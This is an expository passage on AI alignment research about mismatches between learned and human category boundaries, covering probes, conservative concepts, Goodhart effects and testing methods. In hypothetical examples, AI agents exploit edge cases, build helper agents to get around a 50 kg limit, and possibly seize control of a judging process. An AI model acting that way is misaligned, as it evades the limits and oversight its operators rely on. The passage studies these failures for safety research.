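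The effect of the third distance is surprising because the agent has to walk around walls, so only the number of steps should matter. Mini and colleagues conclude that cheese attracts the agent more when it is close in a straight line on the screen. However, they are more confident about the effect of the number of steps, and the two distances are strongly correlated.

The logistic model has the same form as the response curve for hot water, but with three dimensions instead of one. The designers wanted the mouse to get the cheese at any distance, so the curve for the intended goal should be flat, with no correct threshold to compare with the agent's.

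The researchers then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the picture of the maze. In eleven of the channels, the high numbers appeared where the cheese was. When the researchers replaced these channels with copies from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. It changed in only 11% when the copies came from a maze with the cheese in the same place.

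They could also steer the mouse by raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage. The mouse then often went to the matching part of the maze as if cheese were there. This worked less well for places far from the route to the corner. Real cheese also attracted the mouse more strongly than any edit did, so the network probably tracks the cheese in other ways too.

Another edit subtracted the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese. The agent then mostly behaved as if the cheese were hidden, but adding the same difference did not make it seek cheese more often. The agent therefore contained a usable record of where the cheese was even though it often went to the corner, so finding the intended target inside a network does not show that the network will pursue it.

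### Linear probes and the Sokoban agent

Mini and colleagues found the cheese channels by eye. A more systematic tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on an agent's internal activations. For two classes, it calculates

P(yes | g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·g + b)))

where g is the list of activations, w a list of weights and b a constant. Training sets w and b to match labels that the researchers supply, and the agent itself stays unchanged. If the probe is accurate on new cases, the activations contain information about the label in a simple form.

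That alone doesn't show that the agent uses the information. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, went further with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They asked whether the agent plans ahead despite having no built-in planning procedure. For each square of the board, their probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square.

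They first compared these probes with probes given only the board. This control is necessary because a probe might compute the answer itself. The probes on the agent's activations did much better.

Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the predictions became more accurate during the pause, as one would expect if the agent was improving a plan.

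The strongest evidence came from changing the activations. The researchers designed levels in which the agent normally takes a short route over a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. In the last layer, this made the agent solve the level by the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for a control using random weights of similar size. For pushing a box the long way round, the probe's weights succeeded in 80.6% of cases and random weights in 4.1%. In the first layer, the box edits worked only 56% of the time, compared with 32% for random weights.

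This last step matters for a probe on the Pong agent. Suppose the agent's activations contain the height of the opponent's paddle but nothing about the ball. A probe trained to read the ball's height would still be very accurate, because the two heights are almost the same. Only a test that separates the two heights, such as stopping the paddle, would reveal the mistake. Erasing road users from dashcam clips served the same purpose.

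### Whose boundary a probe shows

The labels for the Sokoban probes recorded what the agent later did, so they were about the agent. A probe for "near" or "dangerous" would lack this advantage because its labels would come from people.

Suppose a robot's activations contain its exact distance from a person, and the robot slows down at 0.5 m. Researchers train a probe on those activations with labels from people who call anything up to 1.2 m "near". Training fits the probe to the distance and sets b so that the probe's answer changes at 1.2 m. The probe then classifies every case correctly. With labels from people who call anything up to 2 m "near", the same activations would give an equally accurate probe whose answer changes at 2 m. The same robot slows down at 0.5 m in both cases.

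The probe's threshold therefore reflects the judgements of the people who supplied the labels. The probe's accuracy shows that the robot could tell the cases apart, which helps rule out a perception error, but it doesn't show where the robot changes its behaviour. Finding that point requires measuring a response curve from the robot's own behaviour.

The curves for the trees and the cheese are of this kind, but none of these game studies compares an agent's response curve for a category with people's. A small change to Brown and Young's mazes would allow this comparison. Their objects have a few fixed colours, so the results do not show where "red" ends for an agent trained to reach red crosses. Changing a cross from red to orange in small steps, and asking people to name the same colours, would give curves for both the agent and people.

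## Specifying a goal by means of a human category

Many goals tell a system to bring about something in a category, as in "put the cup within reach" or "keep the room warm". Let H be the human set, meaning the outcomes that people place in the category, and let M be the learned set, meaning the outcomes that the system places in it. M usually contains many outcomes, and the system chooses among them by some other standard, such as effort or speed. If s(x) is the score of outcome x by that standard, an optimizer picks

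x* = the outcome in M with the highest s(x)

The system fails if x* is outside H, and the rate of disagreement in an accuracy test is not enough to determine whether it is. Even a tiny disagreement region makes the system fail every time if it contains x*, while a large one causes no failures if it does not.

### The cup at 80 cm

Suppose a robot has to put a cup within reach of a person sitting at a table. People count a cup as within reach if it is at most 60 cm away, but the robot uses a limit of 80 cm. In a test with random placements, 3% fall between 60 and 80 cm, so the robot classifies 97% of the placements correctly.

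The cup starts at the far end of the table, and the robot saves effort by moving it no further than necessary. The robot therefore stops at 80 cm every time, where the person can't reach the cup, even though the classifier it uses is 97% accurate.

A less thorough robot would fail less often. Suppose that 30% of the random placements are within 80 cm, so that a tenth of these are beyond 60 cm. A robot that picked one of them at random would fail 10% of the time. If it drew n of them and used the one that took the least effort, it would succeed only if all n were within 60 cm. It would fail with probability

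1 − 0.9ⁿ

This is 41% for five placements, 65% for ten and 99.5% for fifty.

Now suppose the robot counts a cup as within reach only up to 40 cm. It carries the cup 20 cm further than necessary, and the person picks it up. This error wastes some effort but doesn't defeat the goal, unless the boundary is so narrow that the robot finds no free spot inside it. An accuracy test counts the two errors the same way.

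However, which error is harmless depends on the goal. Suppose the robot must move medicine out of the person's reach, again with as little effort as possible. With the 80 cm boundary, it leaves the medicine just beyond 80 cm, which is safe. With the 40 cm boundary, it leaves the medicine at 41 cm, where the person can still reach it. No single boundary for "within reach" is on the safe side for both goals, so a cautious robot needs two boundaries and, for either goal, avoids placing objects between them.

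### Why the best outcome is often at the edge

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Edge instantiation* that the highest-scoring solution tends to lie at an extreme edge of the possible solutions. One example is Bill Hibbard's early proposal to give AI the goal of making people smile, with the AI learning from pictures what a smile is. If the AI counted anything shaped like a smiling face, it could produce the most smiles by making each one microscopically small. A system that picked a "smile" at random might occasionally produce something odd, but a system that maximizes the number of smiles does so systematically. Yudkowsky cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values. If the learned category for the cup depends only on distance, the cup's other features are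 unconstrained, and the robot may leave it behind a monitor whenever that saves effort.

Noisy estimates add to the problem. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives an example in which an agent chooses among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of their values have errors with a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and the errors have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is right on average, but the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, which is a bad one about nine times in ten. An optimizer using a learned category will likewise tend to pick the kinds of cases it judges least reliably, because its largest overestimates occur there.

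Optimization does not always cause this damage. The article credits Scott Garrabrant with a counterexample in which two quantities are correlated and normally distributed, so picking the highest value of one is still the best way to get a high value of the other. In the cup example, a robot that had to keep the rest of the table clear would push the cup towards the person, and the error at 80 cm would not matter. Judging whether a mismatch is dangerous therefore requires knowing which outcomes the rest of the objective favors.

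### Conservative concepts

Yudkowsky's proposal is to have the system learn a conservative concept, a simple category that covers the known positive examples and as little else as possible. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates it with numbers. Someone has a category in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. Several categories fit:

- all odd numbers, which is simple
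- the odd numbers from 3 to 19, which is simple and conservative
- the prime numbers from 3 to 19, which is a little more complicated and more conservative
- only 3, 5, 13 and 19, which is conservative but not simple

Suppose a system has to produce the largest number it can from the category. If it has learned "all odd numbers", which has no largest member, it will produce an enormous number unlike any of the examples. If it has learned any of the other three categories, it will produce 19, which the person has already approved.

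The burrito problem applies the idea to a physical task. An AI sees five burritos and five other things, and must then make a burrito that is safe to eat. If none of the examples was poisonous, the simplest rule that separates them doesn't involve poison. Adding a burrito with botulinum toxin as a negative example might not teach the AI to avoid ricin, and adding one with ricin might not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. With a conservative rule, the designers would not have to think of every poison, because the five burritos contained none and a poisoned one would differ from all of them. The rule must still allow a sixth burrito that is not an exact copy.

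The AI has to draw the boundary around the causes of the images, not the images themselves. Two burritos can look identical in a photograph when only one is poisonous, so even a very conservative category of photographs would include both. The robot that held a toy just above a towel posed a similar problem for any camera that did not capture the gap. The AI therefore needs a model of what produced its training images, and the accuracy of that model limits how well a conservative concept can work.

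A rule that requires every feature of a burrito, such as its weight, to lie within the range of the examples excludes more genuine burritos as the number of features grows. The weight of a new, genuine burrito falls within the range of n examples with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is two thirds for five examples. With ten independent features, a genuine burrito passes on all of them with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%. This rule would be terrible for sorting burritos, but it can work for a cook, who needs to make only one burrito that passes and can aim for the middle of every range.

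The Arbital article raises a serious objection to its own proposal. If safety depends on conservatism, the definition of "conservative" must have no loopholes. Even a narrow category may contain a few dangerous members, and a strong optimizer pursuing another goal may find one. Under the rule above, for instance, every ingredient could be within its normal range even though the combination was unlike any burrito people eat.

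Yudkowsky considers two further safeguards. The AI could flag unusual steps in its plan, such as building a nanomachine instead of buying ingredients, and ask a person to check them. This works only if the person can tell whether the step is safe. The AI could also treat an outcome as unusual if it is the only member of the category with some property the optimizer is looking for. But every planned outcome is special in at least one way, because the AI planned it, so this test might reject everything.

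### Is it only a penalty for false positives?

In the comments on the article, readers ask whether a conservative concept is just the result of heavily penalizing false positives. One suggests a formula that weights false positives 100 times as heavily as false negatives and adds a term for complexity. Yudkowsky replies that avoiding false positives is part of the purpose of any classifier, and that the real difficulty is training data that are ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed.

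The cup example shows when the two ideas differ. Suppose a person has told the robot that cups at 20, 35, 45 and 55 cm are within reach and that cups at 90 and 110 cm are not. Every threshold between 55 and 90 cm fits these examples, so there are no false positives, and multiplying their penalty by 100 has no effect. The robot might choose the midpoint, 72.5 cm, whereas a conservative concept would end at 55 cm.

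The difference almost disappears if the robot keeps track of its uncertainty. Suppose it considers every threshold between 55 and 90 cm equally likely. If a wrong "yes" is 100 times as bad as a wrong "no", it should accept a distance x only if

100 × (x − 55)/35 < (90 − x)/35

This gives x < 55.3 cm, which is almost the same as the conservative boundary. So the readers are right about a learner that knows which boundaries are still possible, and Yudkowsky is right about one that only counts its training errors. The reader who suggested the formula adds that the two ideas could differ only in how they detect ambiguity. But the robot has to be uncertain about the right features, because no penalty will make it careful about monitors if it never considers that a monitor might block the cup.

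### A judge instead of a boundary

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) objects that conservative concepts may be unnecessary. He distinguishes two ways to specify a burrito. Developers can rely on the AI to generalize "burrito" from examples as they intended, which he considers hopeless. Or they can define a burrito as whatever a certain judge would accept, where the judge is a process they can actually run, and reward the AI for satisfying it. If "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, an ordinary learner will use that concept on its own, because it leads to fewer rejections.

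Yudkowsky answers that generalizing cautiously from sample burritos seems much easier than building a judge that can detect every poison. The AI might also seize control of the judge, or use a poison that its builders did not know about. Christiano thinks the main question is how powerful the judge must be. If it needs to be only modestly more powerful than the cook, the plan may be practical. A judge that checks 1% of the burritos can use 50 times the cook's resources on each one and still increase total resource use by only half.

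Robot success detectors are judges of this kind, and their bias toward judging attempts successful is a current weakness of the plan. A cautious learner avoids attempts that the detector might reject, but if the detector reliably accepts a toy in mid-air, a cautious robot has no reason to let go. The mismatch is now between the judge's boundary and the human one. That could still be an improvement, because people can run the judge on any case, which makes it easier to test than a concept inside an agent.

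### Do learned and human categories converge?

The problem would be smaller if capable systems ended up with the same categories as people, as John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis suggests. He expects this because some simple summaries of the world are very useful for prediction.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a related result about translation. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

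- mediation: given the variable, X₁ provides no further information about X₂
- redundancy: either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out the variable

Temperature is an example. Two separate portions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so it can be measured in either one. Once the temperature is known, knowing how the molecules move in one portion is practically no help in predicting how they move in the other.

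If Alice's variable is a natural latent, Bob can work it out from any variable of his own that satisfies mediation, because his variable must contain everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, including Alice's variable. Among variables that satisfy mediation, only natural latents have this guarantee, because Bob's variable could be X₁ or X₂ itself, so Alice's must be recoverable from either one alone. If the conditions hold approximately, so does the result.

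*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, argues that systems converge mainly because they are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera may never form the concept "blue". The essay also describes a game in which an agent can turn pixels black or white on a 6 × 6 grid. If the agent earns points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, it has a use for the categories "top half" and "bottom half". An otherwise identical agent that earns points for a white rim and a black centre has a use for "rim" and "centre" instead. An agent with plenty of memory may need no categories, because it can store a separate rule for every pixel. A real network's categories also depended on its task. Training on natural and man-made scenes gave it colour borders unlike people's.

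In a reply, Wentworth says that weaker or more specialized agents may use different abstractions, but they draw them from a discrete set determined by the environment. The more general an agent's abilities, the more of that set it will need. For example, people cannot see infrared or radio waves, but they found these concepts useful as their abilities grew. Wentworth accepts that the hypothesis would be false if generally capable systems with different goals and constraints did not converge.

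*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examined the claim that AI models come to share one representation as they become more capable. After a correction for model size, the models still agreed on which items are close neighbours, but there was little evidence that their overall geometry converged. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the evidence for overall convergence, so that question remains open.

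The distinction between neighbours and distances matters more for category boundaries. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) compared 12 language models with 17 vision models on 1,024 captioned pictures. Larger models generally agreed more on which items are neighbours and on the links that join all the items into one tree. When the score also required the distances to match, only 5 to 6% of the agreement remained. That test was very strict, since a 1% difference in a distance removed 63% of the credit. But agreement also grew less with model size as the test became stricter, which suggests that larger models are not converging on distances as they are on neighbours. All these studies compare models with one another, not with people.

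### Why shared centres do not settle thresholds

If Wentworth is right, capable systems should share the main clusters and dimensions that people use, including the typical cases at the centre of each category. If the critics are right, even these may differ between systems with different sensors or goals. Neither view gives a reason to expect systems and people to share the same threshold on a continuous scale.

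*Where to Draw the Boundaries?*, an essay on categories, argues that which features matter depends on a person's purposes, but how things cluster in those features depends on the world. Ancient sailors had good reason to group dolphins with fish, and biologists have good reason to group them with monkeys. When clusters are far apart, any boundary in the gap sorts the cases the same way, but cases are sometimes spread evenly, as distances and temperatures often are, which leaves no gap for a boundary.

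Overlapping clusters leave the boundary open too, even for learners that agree on their centres. Suppose "near" cases centre on a and "far" cases on b, with the same bell-shaped spread σ. A learner that wants to make as few errors as possible puts the boundary at

(a + b)/2 + (σ²/(b − a)) × ln(p/q)

where p is the share of near cases in its experience and q the share of far ones. With centres at 40 and 100 cm and a spread of 20 cm, a learner that saw three near cases for every far one puts the boundary at 77 cm. One that saw the reverse puts it at 63 cm.

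The theorem about natural latents also does not settle where a category's threshold lies. Temperature meets both conditions, but "hotter than 42°C" meets only redundancy. Either portion of the gas can be used to tell whether "hotter than 42°C" is true, but the portions also share an exact temperature, which that statement does not capture. Redundancy is enough for Bob to work out "hotter than 42°C" from his own variable, but he can work out "hotter than 45°C" just as easily, and the theorem does not determine which of the two "hot" means.

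A calculation by Wentworth and Lorell shows that two measurements can agree on a category in most cases but often disagree near its boundary. Someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and repeats this with the same coin. If all biases are equally likely, the two batches nearly always have the same result. On average, the second leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins whose chance of heads is within about 0.03 of one half, for which it is up to a full bit. An optimizer searching for the fairest coin that still counts as "mostly heads" would pick one of these coins.

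A reader of *Abstractions are not Natural* makes the same distinction, saying that distance is a natural abstraction but the metre is not. The reader's other example is that bees use a different dance for food beyond a certain distance, which may be specific to bees.

### Whose boundary should the system use?

If people's boundaries differ, an agent can copy the human threshold perfectly and still do badly. Only half of people say "yes" at the threshold, so a robot that stops there fails the other half. Suppose the share of people who call a cup at x cm within reach is

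1 / (1 + exp((x − 60)/4))

For 95% of people to accept the placement, the robot has to stop at about 48 cm. A classifier that has to match the majority should switch labels at 60 cm, but a robot that saves effort should aim well inside that boundary. Gao and colleagues similarly set their humanoid robot's limit where only 20% of people would have stopped it.

For a task that affects one person, that person's boundary is the obvious choice. For example, a cup has to be within reach of the person who wants to drink from it. When a robot passes several people in a hallway, it can't follow all their preferences at once. Using the most cautious person's boundary protects everyone, but one unusually cautious person could then keep the robot from getting past.

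The boundary can shift with context even for one person, because she can reach further when standing than when lying in bed. A designer can address some of this by stating the purpose along with the category, for example "within reach, so that she can drink without sitting up". The purpose indicates which features matter and which error is worse. The system still has to work out the boundary for that purpose, and may get it wrong.

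### Margins, cut-offs, graded goals and questions

A margin moves the boundary inward by a fixed amount, but it helps little unless it is at least as large as the mismatch. With a margin of 10 cm, the robot stops at 70 cm instead of 80, and most people still can't reach the cup. A designer who knew the mismatch was 20 cm could correct the boundary itself, so in practice the size of the margin is a guess.

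The system could also base its margin on its own uncertainty. Arbital's article on Goodhart's Curse warns that this margin would shrink as the system learned more about its formal target, even if the target differed from what people want. A margin wide enough to cover every possible error might keep the system from acting at all, and its developers might then switch the margin off in cases that look safe.

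An explicit cut-off, such as 50 cm, replaces the learned boundary with one that anyone can check with a ruler. A round number is also easy to agree on, even if it fits the human category less well. But 50 cm is too far for a small child, and a cut-off restricts only the quantity it applies to. In one of Yudkowsky's thought experiments, an agent that has to fill a cauldron floods the workplace. Its designers then forbid it to move more than 50 kg of material, so it uses the 50 kg to build other agents, which flood the workplace again.

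A graded goal has no cut-off. Suppose the cup starts at 120 cm, and the robot earns 100 points times the share of people who would accept the placement, minus half a point for each centimetre it moves the cup. With the curve above, the best place is at 44.5 cm, where 98% would accept. The weights matter, as they did for the indifference points of driving rewards; if full acceptance earned only 20 points, the robot would do best to leave the cup where it was. The curve must also be right, because with one shifted outward by 20 cm, the robot would stop at 64.5 cm.

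The table shows where the cup ends up in each case and how many people would accept it.

| Specification | Distance | People who accept |
|---|---|---|
| Learned boundary | 80 cm | under 1% |
| Learned boundary with a 10 cm margin | 70 cm | 8% |
| Graded goal with the shifted curve | 64.5 cm | 24% |
| Conservative concept from the six examples | 55 cm | 78% |
| Explicit cut-off | 50 cm | 92% |

The ranking depends on the numbers. A margin of 30 cm would do as well as the cut-off, and a conservative concept would do better if the furthest positive example had been at 45 cm.

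A graded goal also has to level off at some point, or 4,000 buckets of water will count as better than four. According to Yudkowsky, even with a yes-or-no goal of at least four buckets, a very capable agent might keep refilling the cauldron and building helpers to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. An agent that accepts any plan with a 99.9% chance of success might still choose the flood, because the flood meets that standard too.

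Asking the person avoids much of the guesswork. If the robot knows that someone's boundary lies between 55 and 90 cm, each answer can halve the range, and six answers narrow it to about half a centimetre, which is more precise than most people's answers could be. But the robot has to learn from the answers. A robot that saves effort always stops near its boundary, so if it asked about each borderline case without learning, it would ask every time. It also has to recognize which cases are borderline. A robot that is certain its boundary is 80 cm has no reason to ask about a cup at 75 cm, and one that never considers the monitor will not ask whether the person can reach around it.

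## Finding a boundary mismatch before deployment

A robot that is certain its boundary is 80 cm won't ask anyone about it, so its developers have to find the mistake by testing. Suppose they draw test cases at random, and the robot disagrees with people on a share q of all cases. The chance that n tests include none of the cases in the disagreement region is

(1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance of seeing no disagreement is 37%. Reducing it to 5% takes about 3,000 tests. A developer who sees no disagreement in 1,000 tests can be 95% confident only that q is below 0.3%, and a robot that saves effort may still put every cup where the learned boundary and the human category disagree.

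A disagreement is also easy to overlook when it does turn up. With q = 0.001, 1,000 tests contain one such case on average. If 2% of the human labels are mistakes, about 20 other cases will look just like it.

### Nine questions for five metres

Because distance puts cases in order, a tester can find the boundary with far fewer questions. Suppose a model calls an object "near" up to some point between 0 and 5 m. The tester first asks about an object at 2.5 m. If the model answers "near", the boundary is further away, and the tester next asks about 3.75 m. Otherwise, the tester asks about 1.25 m. Each answer halves the remaining stretch, so nine answers narrow 5 m down to just under 1 cm. With objects at random distances, it would take about 1,000 questions for the gap around the boundary to average 1 cm.

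A second search, with people answering, finds the human threshold, and the difference between the two is the threshold shift.

Halving works only if the answer switches once. If a model labels an object "near" up to 1 m and again between 4.0 and 4.3 m, the search will find the first switch and miss the others. Asking about every 25 cm first would reveal the second stretch, but would take 20 more questions.

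### Noise and extra dimensions

Answers near a boundary are often inconsistent, and one wrong answer sends a simple halving search into the wrong half for good. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, analyse a search that never rules anything out completely. Every possible position of the boundary starts with the same weight, and each question goes to the point that splits the total weight in half. If answers are right 60% of the time, the search multiplies the weights on the side that the answer favours by 1.2 and those on the other side by 0.8. For N positions and answers that are right with probability p, the number of questions is roughly

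log₂ N / (1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p))

The table applies this to the 500 one-centimetre positions in 5 m.

| Answers that are right | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9 |
| 90% | 17 |
| 75% | 48 |
| 60% | 309 |

The formula leaves out smaller terms, so the real numbers are somewhat higher. But people rarely hesitate about an object far from their boundary, and Gretta and Price's method accepts any position where the share of "yes" answers is close enough to one half. If the human response curve is logistic with s = 10 cm, between 40% and 60% of people say "near" anywhere within 4 cm of the threshold. A search that stops anywhere in that range locates the human boundary about as precisely as most purposes require.

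Extra dimensions increase the number of questions more than noise does. The boundary for "near" may depend on the object's size, the lighting and the camera angle. With ten values of each, there are 1,000 combinations, and searching each one separately takes 9,000 questions in total, even without noise. At 60% reliability, the total rises to about 309,000.

A better search method can reduce this number if the boundary changes smoothly from one combination to the next. But the standard method for noisy answers requires the possible boundaries and the questions to be ordered together. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) points out that this method does not apply directly when no such order exists, and develops a more general procedure. In practice, testers usually vary a few dimensions and hold the rest fixed.

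### Sweeping one variable

In a sweep, the tester varies one variable while holding everything else fixed, and records the system's answer or behaviour at each value to produce a response curve. A sweep can reveal a threshold shift or a flat curve, and a sweep over a suspected substitute, such as steam, can reveal that the system relies on the wrong dimension. The tester has to know which variable to change and be able to change it alone. To identify a mismatch, the tester also needs human answers for comparison, or a goal that determines the right behaviour.

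Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 copies of one maze in their maze game, with the same walls and starting square for the mouse but the cheese in a different square each time. They then coloured each square by the trained agent's score when the cheese was there. The resulting maps show where the agent stops pursuing the cheese. The agent handled more positions when training included more levels with the cheese away from the corner or used a more advanced method. Each map shows only one of eight agents trained in the same way, so the exact boundary may vary between agents.

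A single average over random mazes would hide this pattern. An agent that reaches all cheese within six squares of the corner would get the same score as one that reaches half of the cheese everywhere, although the two agents need different repairs.

Sweeps of single variables can miss mismatches that appear only when two variables change together. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, changed the colours in a simulated car race after training. The car still drove well when only the road or only the grass changed colour, but much worse when both did. The researchers think the model had learned both to stay on grey and to avoid green, so either cue alone was enough.

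### Letting a program look for the telling cases

Someone has to think of moving the cheese before they can sweep its position. Regret-based training, described earlier as a remedy for goal misgeneralization, automates part of this step because searching for high-regret levels also means searching for the disagreement region.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared it with ordinary training in three games. In one, the cheese usually lies in the corner, and in another it usually lies on a dish. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests, and training levels have few keys and many chests. When the test levels have many keys and few chests, a mouse that has learned to value keys for themselves wastes time collecting more than it can use. The researchers varied the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the unintended one, from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training produced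 the intended behaviour only when this share reached about 10% in the corner and key games, or about 1% in the dish game.

ACCEL, one of the regret-based methods, keeps the levels with the highest regret and makes small random edits to them. When these edits could turn an ordinary level into a telling one, for example by moving the cheese, ACCEL could prevent misgeneralization even if the original levels included no telling ones.

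Calculating regret requires the best possible score in a level. Without a built-in solver, the program used the highest score the agent had reached there as an estimate. This estimate was unreliable in the key game because the agent seldom scored well by chance when there were few chests, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

Regret is also calculated from the reward function, so the search can find situations where an agent earns less reward than it could have, but it can't detect when the reward function itself doesn't match what people want.

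### Paired cases

A paired test compares two cases that differ in one feature. The model's answer should change if that feature is the intended one, and stay the same if it is only a suspected substitute. The steam test for the bath and the edited dashcam clips both work this way.

Pairs are good at revealing that a system uses the wrong dimension or ignores the intended one. They locate a threshold only roughly, because a model that answers "not hot" at 30°C and "hot" at 60°C may switch anywhere in between. The tester must also know the intended feature beforehand and be able to change it without altering anything else, which is easy for a cross in a maze but hard for the tone of a conversation.

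Brown and Young used a similar design, but they put both members of a pair in one maze. Of their 276 pairings, 36 differed only in colour and 60 only in shape. The other 180 differed in both, so Brown and Young estimated the effect of each feature from all the pairings together.

They also tried to predict the choices from the agent's training alone, before any test. In their model, every feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Each round of training raises the target's value to a fixed level and divides the increase among the target's features.

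Suppose the level is 4, all features learn equally fast, and everything starts at 0. Training on a red cross then gives red and cross 2 points each. A red ring already has 2 points from being red, so a second round of training on it adds only 2 more. Red rises to 3 and ring to 1, while cross stays at 2. The model predicts that this agent will choose a blue cross over a blue ring about 73% of the time, although its latest training was on rings. If the second target had been a blue ring, ring would also have reached 2, and the agent would have had no preference between the two shapes.

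The full model allows for agents learning some features faster than others and for training on one feature affecting another. It has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents in the enlarged study. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one round of training, it also predicted the choices of agents with two rounds, and better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of the rounds did nearly as well, so the order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

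Testers could use a prediction like this to decide which pairs to try first. But the researchers supplied the list of colours and shapes, and the model cannot predict a preference for a feature that is not on the list.

### Models that fit the same data but disagree

Developers who don't know which substitute a system may have learned can train several models that all fit the training data and look at where they disagree. *Diversify and Disambiguate*, or DivDis, is an early version of this method by Lee, Yao and Finn (2022). Their example is a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One model may classify by animal and another by background, and both will label these photographs perfectly. A single labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to show which model classifies by animal.

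DivDis trains one network with several output layers, called heads. All heads have to give the right answers on the labelled training cases. On a second, unlabelled collection, in which the features do not always go together, training makes the heads' answers as independent of each other as possible. It does this by reducing their mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

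Here a and b are the answers of two heads to the same case. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because a head can use the same feature as another and still disagree with it on every case by giving the opposite answer. The formula gives such a pair the highest possible value if both answers are equally common, so training pushes the heads away from this solution too. A person then labels the cases on which the heads differ most, and the developers keep the head that answers the most of these cases correctly.

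The task in the main experiment was to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the labelled pictures, every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. The researchers measured accuracy on the hardest of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis with two heads reached 82.4%. Combining two networks trained in the ordinary way gave 34.8%. Using the extra labels to choose between those networks raised this only to 36.0%, apparently because both had learned to rely on the background.

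With four labels from the new collection, DivDis did better than two other methods that used 128 to adapt a network. But on photographs of faces, it scored 55% on the hardest group, compared with 81% for the best competing method, when the researchers tuned both on that group.

The method is designed for cases where a model has learned the wrong dimension. It is less suited to threshold shifts, because anything below the lower of two thresholds on the same scale is also below the higher one, so their answers cannot be independent over a wide range. The method also requires unlabelled cases in which the candidate features do not always occur together. If cows and grass appear only together in the second collection as well, a head that detects cows and a head that detects grass will give the same answers.

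Stuart Armstrong calls the broader skill *concept extrapolation*. The introduction to his series of posts of the same name defines it as taking a concept or goal from a narrow training situation and extending it safely to a more general one. One example is the CoinRun agent with candidate rewards for the coin and for the right end of the level. Armstrong and colleagues also tested a cautious version that tried to satisfy both rewards on average, without a human choosing between them. It reached 65% of the coins, compared with 72% with a human choice and 59% for the standard agent. The two goals rarely conflicted here because the agent could usually pick up the coin and still reach the end. If they had conflicted, for example if one rewarded approaching a person and the other rewarded keeping away, averaging them might have satisfied neither.

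More recent studies show that agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right when they weren't trained to differ. In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), an ensemble (a group of networks trained separately on the same task) learned a simple function of distance, then had to predict its values at distances outside the training range. The networks agreed closely, but all were badly wrong. Because they had the same design, each continued its curve as a straight line in the same direction.

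The same problem occurs when one model answers repeatedly. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave coding models tasks with important details missing. On average, their programs became more varied. But in one collection of Python problems, all ten of a model's programs behaved identically on 50 to 73% of the incomplete tasks, depending on the model. A developer who relied on disagreement to detect ambiguous instructions would have missed these tasks. The same check could miss the ambiguity in "put the cup within reach" if the robot picks 80 cm each time.

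One remedy is to train an ensemble of models to disagree outside the training data. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) does this for agents trained with rewards by requiring each model to differ from a reference model at chosen points near the edge of the training data. This is meant to make the models disagree in unfamiliar situations beyond that edge. Their disagreement marks a case as unfamiliar, but does not show whether the agent's answer is wrong.

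### Hypothetical behaviour for people to label

The search can also start from the agent's reward. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method called ReQueST, which invents behaviour and asks a person to label it before any agent acts on the reward. It has four steps:

1. Record an agent moving around, and train a model on the recordings that predicts what happens after each action.
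2. Use this model as a simulator to construct short stretches of behaviour that would be informative to label.
3. Have a person label each moment as good, unsafe or neutral, train an ensemble of reward models on the labels, and return to step 2.
4. Once the person is satisfied, let an agent plan with the learned reward.

In step 2, ReQueST constructs four kinds of behaviour. The first makes the reward models disagree most, the second has the highest predicted reward, the third has the lowest, and the fourth differs most from what the person has already labelled. The second kind tests for the cup robot's failure by showing the person the outcome an optimizer would choose. If that outcome lies outside the human category, the person can say so before the robot acts.

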